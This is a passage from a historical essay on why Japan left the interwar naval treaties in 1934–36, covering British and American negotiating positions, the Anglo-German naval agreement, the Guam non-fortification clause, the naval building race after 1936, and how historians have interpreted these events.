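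Admiral Sir Ernle Chatfield, the First Sea Lord, replied that Britain could not treat the two navies separately, because Japan built against the United States. If the Americans built without limit, Japan would build more in response, and its fleet would come closer to Britain's in size. To keep its 5:3 margin over Japan, Britain therefore had to keep the United States within limits, which meant accepting parity with the Americans.

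In March 1934 Chatfield proposed that the British fleet should equal the combined fleets of Japan and the strongest European naval power. He left the American navy out of the calculation. Hall points out that Britain needed American cooperation to restrain Japan but also wanted a larger fleet, which the Americans were likely to oppose.

Sir Robert Vansittart, the head of the Foreign Office, took a position between Fisher's and Chatfield's. He agreed with Fisher that Germany came first, because he expected Japan to attack only if Britain was already fighting elsewhere. But he distrusted Japan and did not want to break with the United States over naval limits. He ended the argument by insisting that naval policy as a whole was outside the committee's remit, and a separate committee of ministers took it up as part of the preparations for the conference.

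Fisher had a powerful ally in Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer and later prime minister. In June 1934 Chamberlain proposed that Britain postpone its plan to send a battle fleet to the Far East in an emergency, and that it cut spending on warship construction over five years from £67 million to £55.5 million. He argued that a British deterrent there would not be ready until 1938, that by 1939 Japan could have built enough ships to offset it, and that reconciliation with Japan would make it unnecessary. Most of his colleagues disagreed, but the Admiralty withdrew its building plans for a year because it expected Japan's conduct in the coming talks to prove the case for building.

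### The non-aggression pact

In August, while he was acting prime minister, Chamberlain read a despatch from Sir Robert Clive, the British ambassador in Tokyo. Clive mentioned in passing that Hirota, the Japanese foreign minister, had said Japan would be ready to sign non-aggression pacts with Britain and the United States. Chamberlain asked the Foreign Office why nobody had followed this up.

The Foreign Office objected that a pact would offend the United States, China, the Soviet Union and perhaps the Dutch, and might provoke a Chinese boycott of British goods. Britain would also need guarantees for China that Japan was unlikely to give. Craigie, the only official in favour, regarded the pact as "political camouflage" that might help Japanese leaders accept some form of naval limitation.

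The cabinet told Clive to ask Hirota what he had meant. Hirota was friendly but vague. Clive concluded that Hirota would be happy to see naval limitation end and wanted a pact with Britain only afterwards, to ease Japan's diplomatic position. The British wanted to use the pact to obtain naval limits, so one signed after limitation had ended would not serve their purpose.

Chamberlain and Simon, the foreign secretary, then told the cabinet that any pact would have to protect China, and that Britain should try to bring in the United States. The British also had other reasons for caution. In August Japanese soldiers had attacked the British vice-consul in Mukden, in Manchuria, and Japan was planning an oil monopoly there that would shut out Western companies. Clive raised the pact again in November, as part of a naval bargain, but this led to no agreement.

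Britain attached difficult conditions to the one political concession it considered, which critics can cite as evidence of rigidity. But the condition about China was hard to avoid, because without it Britain would have been promising not to fight Japan while Japan took more of China, where Britain had large interests.

### Two British compromises

The British plan of 7 November 1934 relied on Simon's idea of recognising Japan's equal status without giving it an equal fleet. Each government would separately declare its future building in a nominally voluntary statement negotiated beforehand. The treaty would contain no ratio, but Japan's declared programme would keep its fleet at about the existing proportion. Britain could even accept the common upper limit as a symbol if Japan promised to stay well below it.

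Craigie had already tried voluntary declarations in 1930 and 1931, in a dispute between France and Italy over parity. He thought they would work with Japan only if Japanese policymakers wanted a better ratio purely for prestige. Nobody in London knew whether this was so. Matsudaira's refusal on 19 November suggested that prestige was not their only aim, or at least that they could see through the device.

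Matsudaira had objected to a binding contract, which left open a looser promise. Simon told the Americans on 23 November that Matsudaira had not said whether Japan might declare its programme "without a contractual promise", according to minutes in the U.S. State Department's files. Four days later the British ministers prepared a second plan, which they called the "sloping line". It dropped the demand for a binding commitment and would have let Japan's fleet grow beyond the 5:3 proportion, as long as it grew slowly until 1942. After that Japan could close the gap with Britain much faster.

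Chamberlain proposed this to gain time. Britain could spend the next few years building an air force and army to deter Germany, and would then be better able to deal with a larger Japanese fleet, if it still had to. This was still an offer to change the ratio in practice, so it would be unfair to call Britain as rigid as the United States.

Matsudaira and Yamamoto were willing to discuss the details, but they said they had no instructions and could not commit their government. Yamamoto took the proposal for declared programmes back to Tokyo early in 1935. In May the vice navy minister told the British attaché that Japan would insist on the common upper limit and make no further proposals. Britain again asked for declared programmes in August, and Japan formally refused on 18 October.

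The sloping line was still a poor test of what Japan would have accepted. The British did not tell the Americans about it, and both the British and the Japanese knew that Washington would reject any increase in Japan's ratio, even after 1942. Britain could offer to let Japan catch up with the British fleet, but Japan's naval planners measured their fleet against the American one, and Britain could not promise that the United States would not expand its own.

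### Washington's reasons for refusing

Stanley Hornbeck, who ran the State Department's Far Eastern division, saw no reason to sign any agreement that would make Japan relatively stronger. In March 1934 he argued that the United States could view the failure of the conference "with equanimity", because it would not expose the country to attack or to serious diplomatic pressure.

Hull worried most about how a concession would look. He thought Japan would present any agreement with Britain, however limited, as the return of the old Anglo-Japanese partnership, and would use it throughout the Far East to show that the United States was isolated. He wanted Britain to openly join the Americans in defending the ratio, so that the talks would end with Japan clearly to blame.

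Davis was friendlier to the British and agreed in November 1934 that they should explore a compromise. But he expected Japan to reject it, after which Britain would have to join the American side. He also had to think of Congress, where any sign that he was considering changes to the treaty might look like a concession to Japan. A year later he added a military reason, saying that a material change in the Pacific balance would leave the United States unable to defend Alaska, the Philippines and possibly Hawaii, and put its interests in China at Japan's mercy.

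Hall adds that the Americans believed they could win a naval race if they could not get superiority by treaty, and that a race might even be popular because it would create jobs. The Americans therefore had little to lose by refusing, while Britain feared a race it could not afford.

Washington also discouraged British attempts at compromise. On 7 November, the day the British put their first plan to Japan, the *Daily Herald* in London published a leak of it. Hull assumed that Craigie had tried to hide the plan from Davis. Five days later *The Times* printed an interview in which Roosevelt warned Britain not to give up cooperation with the United States for an agreement with Japan. The newspaper and the Foreign Office had rewritten parts of the interview to make it less threatening. Later that month MacDonald told Davis that it would be "the simplest thing in the world" to revive the Japanese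 alliance, but he continued to seek American cooperation.

At least one American official, Eugene Dooman, who was in charge of Japanese affairs at the State Department, doubted the policy. He feared that a united Anglo-American front might make Japan refuse to negotiate. He thought that if Japan was going to leave the treaties anyway, it was better not to give it an excuse. But even he wanted to avoid any quarrel with Britain that might encourage the Japanese.

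American officials had considered what would happen if the treaties ended, and they preferred that to a weaker position in the Pacific. Their refusal to change the ratios was therefore deliberate, and it supports the charge that the two powers failed to adapt better than anything Britain did. The Americans had coherent reasons, but they never found out whether Japan would have settled for less than parity.

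### What Britain gave Germany

Britain was much more accommodating to Germany. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German fleet to 108,000 tons. When talks opened in London on 4 June 1935, Hitler's envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, immediately demanded that Britain recognise Germany's decision to build to 35 percent of British strength, or about 400,000 tons, nearly four times the Versailles limit. Simon was furious, but the cabinet agreed the next day, and Britain had told Germany by 6 June.

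Craigie had intended to set aside a German demand for 35 percent, as he had done with Japan's common upper limit. He had also complained that Britain was returning to ratios just after abandoning them in its dealings with Japan. He gave way because Germany seemed certain to build the ships with or without British consent. He told the French ambassador that it was a question of agreeing to "something inconvenient lest the worst befall".

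The same reasoning could have applied to Japan, which was also going to escape its limits. But Hitler asked for a ratio and said he would permanently accept a much smaller fleet than Britain's, while Japan rejected every ratio and claimed equality. The United States could also, in practice, veto an agreement with Japan, whereas no third power could veto the German one. France was angry about the German agreement, but Britain did not need its signature.

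Chatfield's arithmetic also shows why a concession to Germany made one to Japan harder. He put the Japanese fleet at 64 percent of British strength. With Germany at 35 percent, the two together would have 99 percent, so Britain could just match them both.

| Japanese fleet, as share of British | German fleet, as share of British | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 35% | 99% |
| 70% | 35% | 105% |
| 100% | 35% | 135% |

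The first row is Chatfield's estimate, and the others apply his method to a larger Japanese fleet. The Admiralty accepted the German demand on condition that the ratio between the British and Japanese fleets did not change. By June 1935, then, Britain had used up on Germany most of the margin it might have had for concessions to Japan.

The concession did not achieve much. The Germans announced on 20 June that they meant to reach the full 35 percent by 1942, and that this was the slowest programme they would consider. France refused to discuss naval limits for about six months. The agreement came too late to affect Japan's notice, and Hall finds that it did not change Japan's position in 1935. It proves that Britain would revise a treaty when it saw no alternative, but it does not prove that a similar offer would have kept Japan in the naval treaties.

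### Miura's comparison of three conferences

Miura Hiroyuki compares the conferences of 1921–22, 1930 and 1935–36 as cases of coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to persuade another side to do something. He takes five conditions for success from the political scientist Alexander George. One is a positive inducement, which Miura treats as reassurance, a promise that makes the other side less afraid of agreeing.

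| Condition | 1921–22 | 1930 | 1935–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coercing side cares more about the outcome | Yes | No, all three powers wanted limits | No, Japan cared more about ending them |
| Its demand is clear | Yes, 60 percent | Yes, 60 percent | Yes, 60 percent |
| Its threat is strong enough | Yes, Japan feared losing its international standing | Yes, for the same reason | No |
| The other side feels it must decide quickly | Yes | Less than in 1922 | No, the urgency was on the British and American side |
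| It offers reassurance | No new bases in the Pacific | Nearly 70 percent in auxiliaries | Only a British non-aggression pact |

Miura cites Japanese statements to support the first two entries on reassurance. In 1921 Kato Tomosaburo told Balfour that American plans for bases in the Philippines and Guam alarmed the Japanese public, and that an understanding about them would be a great relief. In 1930 Wakatsuki, the chief delegate, advised Tokyo that the Americans had in effect conceded 70 percent. He counted submarine parity as a further concession and doubted that Japan could get more.

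Miura argues that the 60 percent ratio was itself the source of Japan's worry in 1935–36. The United States could not reassure Japan while insisting on the ratio, and a British promise was no substitute for better relations with Washington. This supports the charge that Britain and the United States offered too little. But Miura also argues that Japan no longer valued American cooperation as it had in 1922 and 1930, and he thinks its delegates were never very serious about reaching a treaty. If so, a better offer might also have failed.

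It is hard to tell how much the missing reassurance mattered, because there are only three conferences to compare and five conditions that might explain their outcomes. By 1935 the American threat had also weakened and Japan's wish to leave had grown, and either change could have produced the same result.

Miura acknowledges that he relied on published histories and did not trace Japan's decisions through the original telegrams. He did not examine British or American records either, so he cannot say whether those governments thought of their concessions as reassurance. He also treats each delegate as speaking for a whole government, a serious simplification for Japan, where the navy and the Foreign Ministry often wanted different things. The British records that Hall used fill part of the gap. They include a larger concession than the pact, the sloping line, which Miura's comparison omits.

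### Would any offer have been enough?

Hall calls the British search for a middle course "the pursuit of a mirage". He thinks British ministers chose it because it lay between the two sides in their own cabinet, and that they had little reason to believe Japan would accept it. By November 1934 they were also too late to prevent the notice, because Tokyo had already decided to give it.

An earlier Japanese statement is more ambiguous. In July Captain Shimomura Shosuke of the Naval General Staff visited Washington and London to discuss the coming conference. He told the American naval attaché in Tokyo that delegates who agreed to the present ratio could not return to Japan to live. But he also said that Japan might be content with its existing total tonnage, with some changes in ship types, if the powers recognised its right to build what it thought necessary.

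Shimomura seems to have been describing something close to the first British plan, which offered equality in principle but little change in practice. His government rejected that plan because it would have bound Japan to the old ratios. When Britain dropped that condition, the Japanese navy still insisted on the common upper limit. Shimomura may have been sincere, but Britain and the United States would have had to give up their treaty advantage and trust Japan not to build up to the new limit. Few governments would have accepted that from a country that had just conquered Manchuria.

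The case against Britain and the United States is stronger for 1933, when Japan's latest formal proposals still contained ratios. Britain responded in its draft disarmament convention that March by proposing to keep the existing naval limits until the end of 1936 and leave everything else to the next conference. Late in 1933 the Admiralty twice suggested opening talks with the other naval powers, but Britain did not send formal invitations until May 1934. By then many of the Japanese officers most likely to welcome a compromise had lost their posts. Even a prompt offer would have had to satisfy American planners who believed that any increase for Japan endangered the Philippines.

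It is harder to argue that clinging to the ratios caused the walkout, at least in Britain's case, because Britain had publicly renounced them in July 1935. Before the conference, Roosevelt also accepted that if Japan withdrew, the other powers might have to settle for limits on the size of ships. Japan, for its part, offered to let Britain exceed the common upper limit because of its wider responsibilities, but the Japanese delegates had instructions to sign nothing without parity with the United States. Davis and Craigie suggested a temporary arrangement for a few years until relations improved, though Davis would allow no material change in the Pacific balance. When the Japanese left, a State Department official wrote to Davis that it would "not do any harm" for Japan to be the only power refusing general discussions until it got its way.

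## What Japan expected leaving to cost: Pacific bases and an American building race

The Washington treaty limited the American fleet and banned new Pacific bases. By ending it, Japan left the United States free from 1937 to build as many warships as it could pay for and to fortify Guam and the Philippines. The United States was much richer than Japan, so each of the six explanations has to account for why Japan's leaders accepted this risk.

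### What the non-fortification clause was worth

Guam lies about 3,300 miles west of Hawaii, but only 1,500 miles from Manila and 1,356 from Yokohama, according to Time's *National Defense Windy Guam*. Senator Walsh, who had tried in 1930 to commit the United States to building up to the treaty limits, reports in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (1944) that in December 1919 the army and navy jointly proposed a first-class naval base in Guam's Apra Harbor, with a garrison strong enough to hold the island against any attack. The Washington treaty stopped the plan.

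American planners used a rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base. This gives a rough idea of how much the clause helped Japan. Suppose an American fleet of 100 met a Japanese fleet of 60 near Guam. If the Americans had come from Hawaii, they would fight with a strength of about 67, and Japan's fleet would be 90 percent as strong. If they had a fully developed base at Guam, they would fight at 100, and Japan's fleet would be only 60 percent as strong. Japan would then have to enlarge its fleet by half to get back to 90 percent. Guam could not have replaced Pearl Harbor so completely, but even a fraction of this effect would have mattered as much as the ten points between the ratio Japan had and the ratio its navy wanted.

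The clause also barred new repair facilities. An American battleship badly damaged off Manila would probably have had to sail about 4,800 miles to Hawaii for major repairs, while a Japanese one could have returned to Japan.

According to the trial record of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1946), Norman Davis told Admiral Nagano in London on 17 December 1935 that the clause keeping the Philippines unfortified had removed the threat of aggression. Admiral Standley said that it made Japanese waters as secure as Californian ones. Nagano answered that the American navy could still gather in East Asian waters and threaten Japan. He called the Philippines a constant threat because they lay beside sea routes important to Japan. This was a reasonable argument against a larger American fleet, but also for keeping the Philippines unfortified, and Japan had already given notice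 ending the treaty that did so.

### Why the navy gave the clause up

One possible reason is that Japan wanted to fortify its own islands. The islands it governed under the League mandate stretched across the American route to the Philippines. In an interview that Grew sent to Washington in September 1933, Osumi, the navy minister, said that heavy bombers could reach Japan from these islands, and that in hostile hands they would directly threaten its defence. His argument also applied to Guam, which is in the same chain and already belonged to the United States.

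But ending the Washington treaty did not free Japan to fortify the mandated islands, because the non-fortification clause did not cover them. *Prepared Statement and Report*, which the retired American admiral Richardson wrote for the Tokyo trial, lists three other agreements that banned bases there: the Treaty of Versailles, the mandate itself, and a separate 1922 treaty between Japan and the United States. Japan's notice freed it to fortify only the islands nearer home, such as the Bonins, the Ryukyus and Formosa.

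Japan later ignored the bans. A captured Japanese map dated 10 August 1940 shows extensive fortifications on Wotje, in the Marshalls. Although Richardson was helping to prove that Japan had prepared for aggression, he claimed only that the work there had begun by mid-1940 at the latest. Outsiders found it hard to check, and Walsh reports that Japan turned down all four American requests for a naval vessel to visit the islands. A government prepared to break three agreements in secret did not need to end a fourth, which said nothing about the islands, in order to fortify them.

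Longer-range ships may also have made the clause less valuable. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, then chief of naval operations, recommended longer-range submarines and more carrier aviation to make up for the missing bases. By the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, new American submarines and carriers could cruise twice as far as their predecessors. The US Navy also now planned to build bases as it advanced in wartime, which the clause could not prevent.

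A ship with longer range could reach the western Pacific without refuelling, but it would still need somewhere there to make repairs. American officers still considered bases important, even if the Japanese navy thought the clause had lost most of its value. In December 1938 a board under Admiral Arthur Hepburn reported that a strong base at Guam would give the Philippines "practical immunity" from a major attack and hamper any Japanese naval advance to the south.

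The simplest reason is that Japan could not keep the clause without the ratio. In November 1934 Matsudaira was willing to discuss keeping it, so Japan apparently did not object to the clause itself. But the Americans had granted it in exchange for Japan accepting a 60 percent ratio, and some of them thought they had already given too much. Andrade reports that during the Senate's 1930 debate on the London treaty, George Moses of New Hampshire proposed declaring that a 70 percent ratio in auxiliaries cancelled the freeze on bases. Japan could hardly expect to claim full equality and still keep American bases frozen. This explains why Japan gave up the clause along with the ratio, but not why its navy thought it could bear the loss.

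### Congress and Guam

Losing the treaty's limits on American bases would have seemed bearable to anyone who expected Congress not to pay for new ones. Hughes had expected the same in 1921, which was why he gave up the right to build them. Andrade is certain that Congress would have refused the navy's requests for bases in the western Pacific even without a treaty. In March 1934 Congress also promised the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition, which gave it less reason to spend money defending them.

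Events after 1936 support this forecast. The House Naval Affairs Committee, not the navy, asked for the study that became the Hepburn report. The Hepburn board estimated that all the bases it proposed, in the Pacific and elsewhere, would cost $326 million. The president allowed the navy to request $65 million. The navy cut the number of proposed air bases from 25 to 12 and dropped every destroyer, submarine and mine base. It asked for just $5 million for Guam, to pay for a breakwater, dredging and seaplane ramps.

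On 23 February 1939 the House struck out even this sum for Guam by 205 votes to 168, then approved the other eleven bases by 368 to 4. Some opponents feared that the harbour works would lead to a fortress and provoke Japan. Representative Hamilton Fish called Guam "a dagger at the throat of Japan". Others objected to extending American commitments so far across the Pacific. After consulting the president, the Senate left the item out.

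Walsh insists that Congress never voted on fortifying Guam, and he is right about the wording of the bill. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of naval operations, told senators that defences strong enough to make the island difficult to take would cost about $80 million, and a really safe base about $200 million. But the House had refused to spend $5 million on a harbour, so it was unlikely to approve $200 million for a fortress. In February 1940 it again removed money for Guam, by 123 votes to 114, according to the Press Association's *Guam Island*. A year later opinion had changed. The House Naval Committee heard secret testimony about East Asia and unanimously backed developing Guam as a "lookout station" for naval aircraft (Reading Eagle's *Island bases get approval*, 1941). By then the clause had been gone for four years, and the United States still had no fortress at Guam.

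A Japanese officer who predicted this in 1934 would have been right, but the votes cannot prove that anyone did. The closest evidence is more general. Kawajiri, whom Miura cites, argues that Japanese leaders concluded from America's failure to impose even economic sanctions over Manchuria that Washington would do nothing serious unless they touched its vital interests.

### What Japanese leaders said about a race

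Japanese leaders knew that the treaties saved money. In the interview that reached Washington in September 1933, Osumi acknowledged that the limits on battleships had restrained competition and eased the burden on taxpayers. He dismissed talk of a naval race with the United States, arguing that both countries were building only within treaty limits, even as he complained that the treaties no longer protected Japan.

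Grew wrote in his covering despatch that Japan's naval leaders were in a quandary. They had expected to arrive at the 1935 conference with a navy built up to its limit, facing an American navy that was hardly 75 percent effective. The new American programme had upset this calculation. They now had to choose between keeping the ratio, which would outrage the public they had stirred up, and beginning what Grew called "a hopeless competition with far wealthier nations". This was an American diplomat's reading, but the Japanese politician Hamaguchi had also argued in 1930 that Japan could not win a building race, and his colleague Wakatsuki said much the same in 1933.

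A year later the navy was telling the public not to worry. In its guidelines for shaping opinion, dated September and October 1934, it said that "considering the national situation in the various countries", a building race would not necessarily follow if the London talks failed. If one did begin, the authorities were confident that Japan could defend itself by its own measures, and the navy concluded that "the people should not be afraid of it".

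At the Tokyo trial the defence objected that the document was unsigned and that a clerk might have written it. The court admitted it because it came from the Navy Ministry's archives. A more serious problem is that the document was propaganda. It shows what the navy wanted people to believe, and the navy had an obvious reason to play down the consequences of its policy. The phrase about the national situation probably referred to the depression and to American reluctance to spend, but the guidelines gave no figures for foreign budgets or shipyards.

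Yamamoto sounded optimistic too. When Simon asked in London about future building, Yamamoto suggested that Britain and the United States might gradually reduce their programmes as Japan increased its own, until the three fleets were equal. He was negotiating, so this may have been more a proposal than a forecast, and nothing the Americans had said gave him reason to expect it.

The doubters had better arguments about money. Takahashi Korekiyo, finance minister for most of these years, resisted higher military spending, and Kobayashi had warned that naval spending could exhaust a country. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, some diplomats and generals also warned that provoking foreign hostility and an arms race was folly, but the admirals ignored them. The navy's plan for giant battleships was an answer of sorts to these objections.

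Standley warned Nagano in December 1935 that without an agreement Japan would be free to build up to the American level if it could, but he did not doubt that the United States would then build to keep its lead. Speaking only for himself, he suggested a temporary treaty that would replace the ratio with building programmes for several years and recognise in its preamble every country's right to an adequate navy. Nagai, the other chief Japanese delegate, at first feared that this would be the ratio system in disguise, but he showed interest after Standley explained further. Four weeks later, in January 1936, the Japanese delegation walked out. Japan thereby gave up a chance to slow the building race, but not the freeze on bases, which was already due to lapse.

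### The race after 1936

The United States did not authorise a fleet above the old treaty limits until 17 May 1938, when it passed a law raising the authorised tonnage of its fighting ships by about 23 percent. Opponents in the Senate demanded concrete evidence that the country was in danger of attack and wanted to balance the budget first. Twenty-eight senators and a hundred representatives voted against the law. But a House attempt to remove three new battleships from it failed by 114 votes to 273, according to Voteview's *75th Congress > House > Vote 114* (1938).

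Two laws of June and July 1940 roughly doubled the authorised fleet. The larger, the Two-Ocean Navy Act of 19 July, added about 70 percent. Together with the 1938 law, they allowed a navy almost two and a half times the treaty size.

Authorised ships take years to build, and for a while Japan did well. According to *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a later account of Japanese naval planning, the navy estimated in late 1941 that it had about 70 percent of American strength, or 75 percent excluding obsolete vessels on both sides. It had wanted a 70 percent ratio since 1921, and reached it five years after the treaties expired. Richardson counted ten Japanese aircraft carriers in December 1941 against six American ones, only three of them in the Pacific. If both navies had built up to the limits of 1922 and 1930, Japan would have had 64 percent of the American tonnage.

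It did not expect to stay there. The United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000. The navy's projection follows, with fighting power calculated by Lanchester's square law.

| Year | Japan's fleet as share of American | Japanese fighting power, if American is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | About 70% | 0.49 |
| 1943 | About 50%, on the most optimistic view | 0.25 |
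| 1944 | 30% or less | 0.09 or less |

Japanese planners thought their yards could build at most 300,000 tons a year, even if the whole country concentrated on shipbuilding. They put American capacity at well over three times Japan's, and believed mass production and converted merchant ships could raise it to five or six times. Nagano had led the walkout from the conference that might have limited American building. In November 1941, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, he used the worsening outlook to argue for preparing to fight soon.

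### Will, capacity and provocation

Japan's mistake about American capacity was the smallest of its errors. Its leaders had known for years that the United States could outbuild them. At Geneva in 1927, an American admiral had threatened them with a race backed by "unlimited wealth". The Japanese navy may have underestimated how fast American yards could expand, but its forecast for 1944 shows that it understood the imbalance well enough once it calculated the figures. It had gone ahead in 1934 because it hoped that the Americans would not use their full capacity, or that better Japanese ships would make up for the imbalance.

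The Japanese navy was partly right about American will. Congress refused to develop Guam in 1939 and 1940, and even the 1938 building law met strong opposition. But warships, unlike distant bases, provided work in American shipyards and did not commit the country to defending a particular island. The depression had become a reason for Roosevelt to enlarge the American navy, though it might have seemed likely to keep it small.

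The worst misjudgement Japan's leaders made was to assume that their own conduct would not change American will. After the walkout, Japan refused in March 1937 to accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns. It told Washington in June that limiting quality alone would drive countries to compete in numbers. In July it went to war with China. In February 1938, after persistent reports of oversized Japanese ships, the United States, Britain and France agreed to send Tokyo identical notes. Japan rejected their proposals to exchange information about construction, and Congress passed its naval expansion law that May. Each of Japan's actions made it easier for the American navy's supporters to win votes.

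Congress might have demanded the great fleet expansion of July 1940 even if Japan had stayed in the treaties, because Germany had defeated France a month earlier. Before 1941, Japanese hostility strengthened the case in Congress for building ships, but the fear of provoking Japan weakened the case for a base on Guam.

On the evidence of 1934, Japan could reasonably expect Guam to remain undefended for some years, but it had much less reason to expect that leaving the treaties would not start a building race. In March, six months before Japan settled its policy, the Vinson-Trammell Act had committed the United States to a fleet of full treaty strength, and only the treaties prevented Congress from going further. A cautious planner could still have argued that Japan would lose ground either way, because American building was about to end Japan's near-equality in auxiliaries. But the treaties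 limited that decline, leaving Japan with roughly 64 percent of American tonnage if both countries built all they were allowed. Outside the treaties, Japan's share could fall further, and Japan had to rely on American restraint while giving the Americans more reasons to abandon it.

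## How historians have divided, and the evidence that separates their views

Historians disagree about why Japan left the naval treaties partly because they have worked from different records. Hall relied on British and American archives, so his account is strongest on what those two governments offered and why. Historians who use Japanese records can say more about what the Japanese navy wanted, but they are limited to the files that survived August 1945, when the Japanese armed services burned many of them.

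### The Tokyo trial and the moderate navy

The first influential account came from the Allied tribunal in Tokyo. In 1946 prosecutors charged 28 Japanese leaders with conspiring from 1928 to 1945 to dominate East Asia by aggressive war, and most of the judges accepted the charge. In this account, Japan ended the naval treaties to build the fleet it would need for such a war. *The Breakdown in Democracy in 1930s Japan* (Young, 2024) describes how the tribunal shaped the early view that prewar Japanese politics was open to a "military seizure of power".

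The conspiracy account explains why Japan wanted ships, but it assumes that the army, the navy and a series of cabinets followed one plan. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Inoue's work on 1933, when the army was ready to negotiate over naval limitation and the navy was not. The court also came too late to question most of the men behind the policy of 1934. Kato Kanji had died in 1939, Osumi in 1941, Yamamoto in 1943 and Suetsugu in 1944. Prince Fushimi died in 1946 without being charged, and Nagano died in January 1947 while on trial.

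These deaths affected later histories. Okada, Nomura, Kobayashi Seizo, Yamanashi and Hori, who had all favoured naval limitation in 1930, outlived the war and could give their own accounts of it. The tribunal sentenced six generals and Hirota, the former foreign minister, to hang, but no admirals. Many Japanese came to think of the navy as a moderate service that the army had dragged into war. This view fits the naval treaties badly, whatever its merits for 1941, because most of the pressure to leave them came from the navy.

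### From conspiracy to bureaucratic politics

In 1962 and 1963 a group of Japanese scholars published *Taiheiyo senso e no michi* ("The Road to the Pacific War") in seven volumes, with a supplement of documents. They were more interested in how each ministry and staff had reached its decisions than in guilt. The supplement includes the message Kato Tomosaburo sent home from the Washington conference, in which he wrote that a country without money could not fight, however well armed.

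Crowley's 1966 book and Pelz's 1974 book brought much of the Japanese evidence to readers of English. Crowley rejected the Tokyo tribunal's claim of a conspiracy but still saw the policy as deliberate, while Pelz paid more attention to the admirals. Both made Japan's policy look more reasoned than the tribunal had, though neither thought it wise.

Asada Sadao has probably done the most to change how historians see the navy, partly by revising his own view. He described the quarrel between the two Katos in an earlier English essay, *Japanese Admirals and the Politics of Naval Limitation*. Like most historians at the time, he believed that Kato Tomosaburo had left the navy an orthodox policy of limitation, which loyal officers in the ministry carried into the 1930s. In 1993 he argued in a Japanese book and an English article, *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, that the orthodoxy belonged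 to Kato Tomosaburo's opponents. The article also appeared as a chapter of *The Washington Conference* (1994).

Asada points out that since 1907 the navy had planned on having 70 percent of American strength, building a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and treating the United States as the enemy against which it measured itself. Kato Tomosaburo gave up all three policies at Washington, so Kato Kanji could present himself as the defender of the navy's tradition. If Asada is right, the treaties of 1922 and 1930 need more explanation than the 1934 notice of withdrawal, because in 1934 the navy was returning to what most of its officers had always wanted.

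Takamitsu Yoshie (2003), in *The Japanese Navy and Anglo-American Responses to Interwar "Globalization"*, finds that the treaty and fleet factions had both learned from the First World War that economic strength and public support would decide a long war, and that Japan was badly placed to fight one. This casts doubt on another part of the usual contrast, in which only the treaty faction understood modern war. The factions disagreed about the United States, which the treaty faction trusted enough to put off preparing for such a war. Kato Kanji of the fleet faction did not trust it, and wanted a large fleet in peacetime because the Americans could build one so quickly once fighting began.

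This helps to explain why the treaty faction weakened after 1931. Its policy depended on peace with the United States, and the army's conquest of Manchuria made war easier to imagine, so an officer could change sides without having become more ignorant or emotional.

Recent work has returned to the negotiations and to Japan's institutions. In a 2017 study of the preliminary talks, summarised by Miura, Kotani Ken finds that all three governments wanted security without a building race but had incompatible ideas of how to achieve it. Fatton argues that the navy was doing its duty when it opposed limits it thought dangerous, and that the government should have put diplomacy first. He blames defects in civil-military relations dating from the early Meiji era, the decades after 1868. In a later book, he adds that the navy gradually persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.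 He writes that Japan "overbalanced in a myopic but conscious way".

Defects that old cannot by themselves explain why the navy lost in 1922 and 1930 but won in 1934. Fatton's account of gradual persuasion explains this change better, but it depends on evidence of what ministers believed at each stage, where the Japanese records are thinnest.

Historians' opinions of the treaties also affect how much importance they give to Japan's departure. O'Brien (2017), in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*, notes that contemporaries welcomed the treaties as a new era, while later critics blamed them for encouraging dictators. He considers them useful but limited, and unable to stop aggression by themselves. On that view, the breakdown of 1936 removed one of several restraints and led less directly to Pearl Harbor than the title of Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* suggests.

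### What the Japanese records added

Some of the best evidence survived because individuals kept their own copies. Enomoto Juji, the navy's adviser on international law, attended every naval conference between the wars and kept a large collection of papers. Asada read them at Enomoto's house and interviewed him there. Parts of the collection are now in two Japanese defence libraries, one of which also holds Hori's papers.

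These papers revealed how badly the members of the 1930 Japanese delegation worked together. Wakatsuki, its leader, sent his most secret telegrams in Matsudaira's embassy codes to keep them from the naval advisers, but the Japanese navy's codebreakers read them. The advisers telegraphed their objections to Tokyo without telling Wakatsuki, and junior officers sent their own without telling the advisers. On 26 March Wakatsuki and Takarabe, the navy minister, sent home opposite recommendations. A historian who had only the British and American files would miss these divisions and think the delegation was reaching a decision as a single body.

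The published edition of Kato Kanji's diary also prints memoranda by his allies, one of which provides important support for the argument about China. On 8 June 1934, Suetsugu, a leading opponent of the treaty, wrote that the army had been able to act in Manchuria because the navy commanded the western Pacific, and that naval limitation and Manchuria were therefore inseparable. He wrote this three months before Japan settled its policy, whereas Nomura spoke after the decision.

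Takamitsu suspects that Suetsugu was also defending the navy's importance at home. Army officers doubted that they owed the navy much. Hata Shunroku, a future army minister, wrote in his diary that it was absurd for the navy to start a fight at Shanghai and then ask the army for help. If Takamitsu is right, Suetsugu invoked Manchuria at least as much to get ships for the navy as out of concern for Manchuria's defense.

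Diaries and recollections have their own faults. Hori disliked Suetsugu, and Kato recorded his own side of every quarrel. Survivors who talked to historians decades later knew how the war had ended, which gave them reason to remember having had doubts. A letter written in 1930 is usually better evidence than a later memoir of that year, but a memoir may be the only record of a conversation.

Japan's armed services burned records in 1945, and nobody has a full list of what they destroyed. If historians find no staff paper weighing the drawbacks of leaving the treaties, the navy may never have written one, or someone may have burned it. Enough records survived for Asada to follow the navy closely up to 1930, but Ota (2004) could still say, in the research report *The Navy's Policy-Making Process in the 1930s*, that few scholars had studied the conferences of that decade. This is one reason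 the work on Osumi's removals is so recent.

The two literatures are therefore useful for different questions. Work based on Western archives shows which offers Britain and the United States considered, but it tends to treat Japan as a single negotiator whose motives have to be guessed. Japanese work shows who opposed whom in the navy, though it can make the foreign offers seem almost irrelevant. The division is far from complete, since Crowley and Pelz used Japanese material and Takamitsu found some of her most useful evidence in American naval intelligence files.

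### Where the explanations disagree

Most of the six explanations can account for the notice in hindsight. They differ more in what they imply would have happened in other circumstances. The predictions below simplify each explanation by treating it as the only cause.

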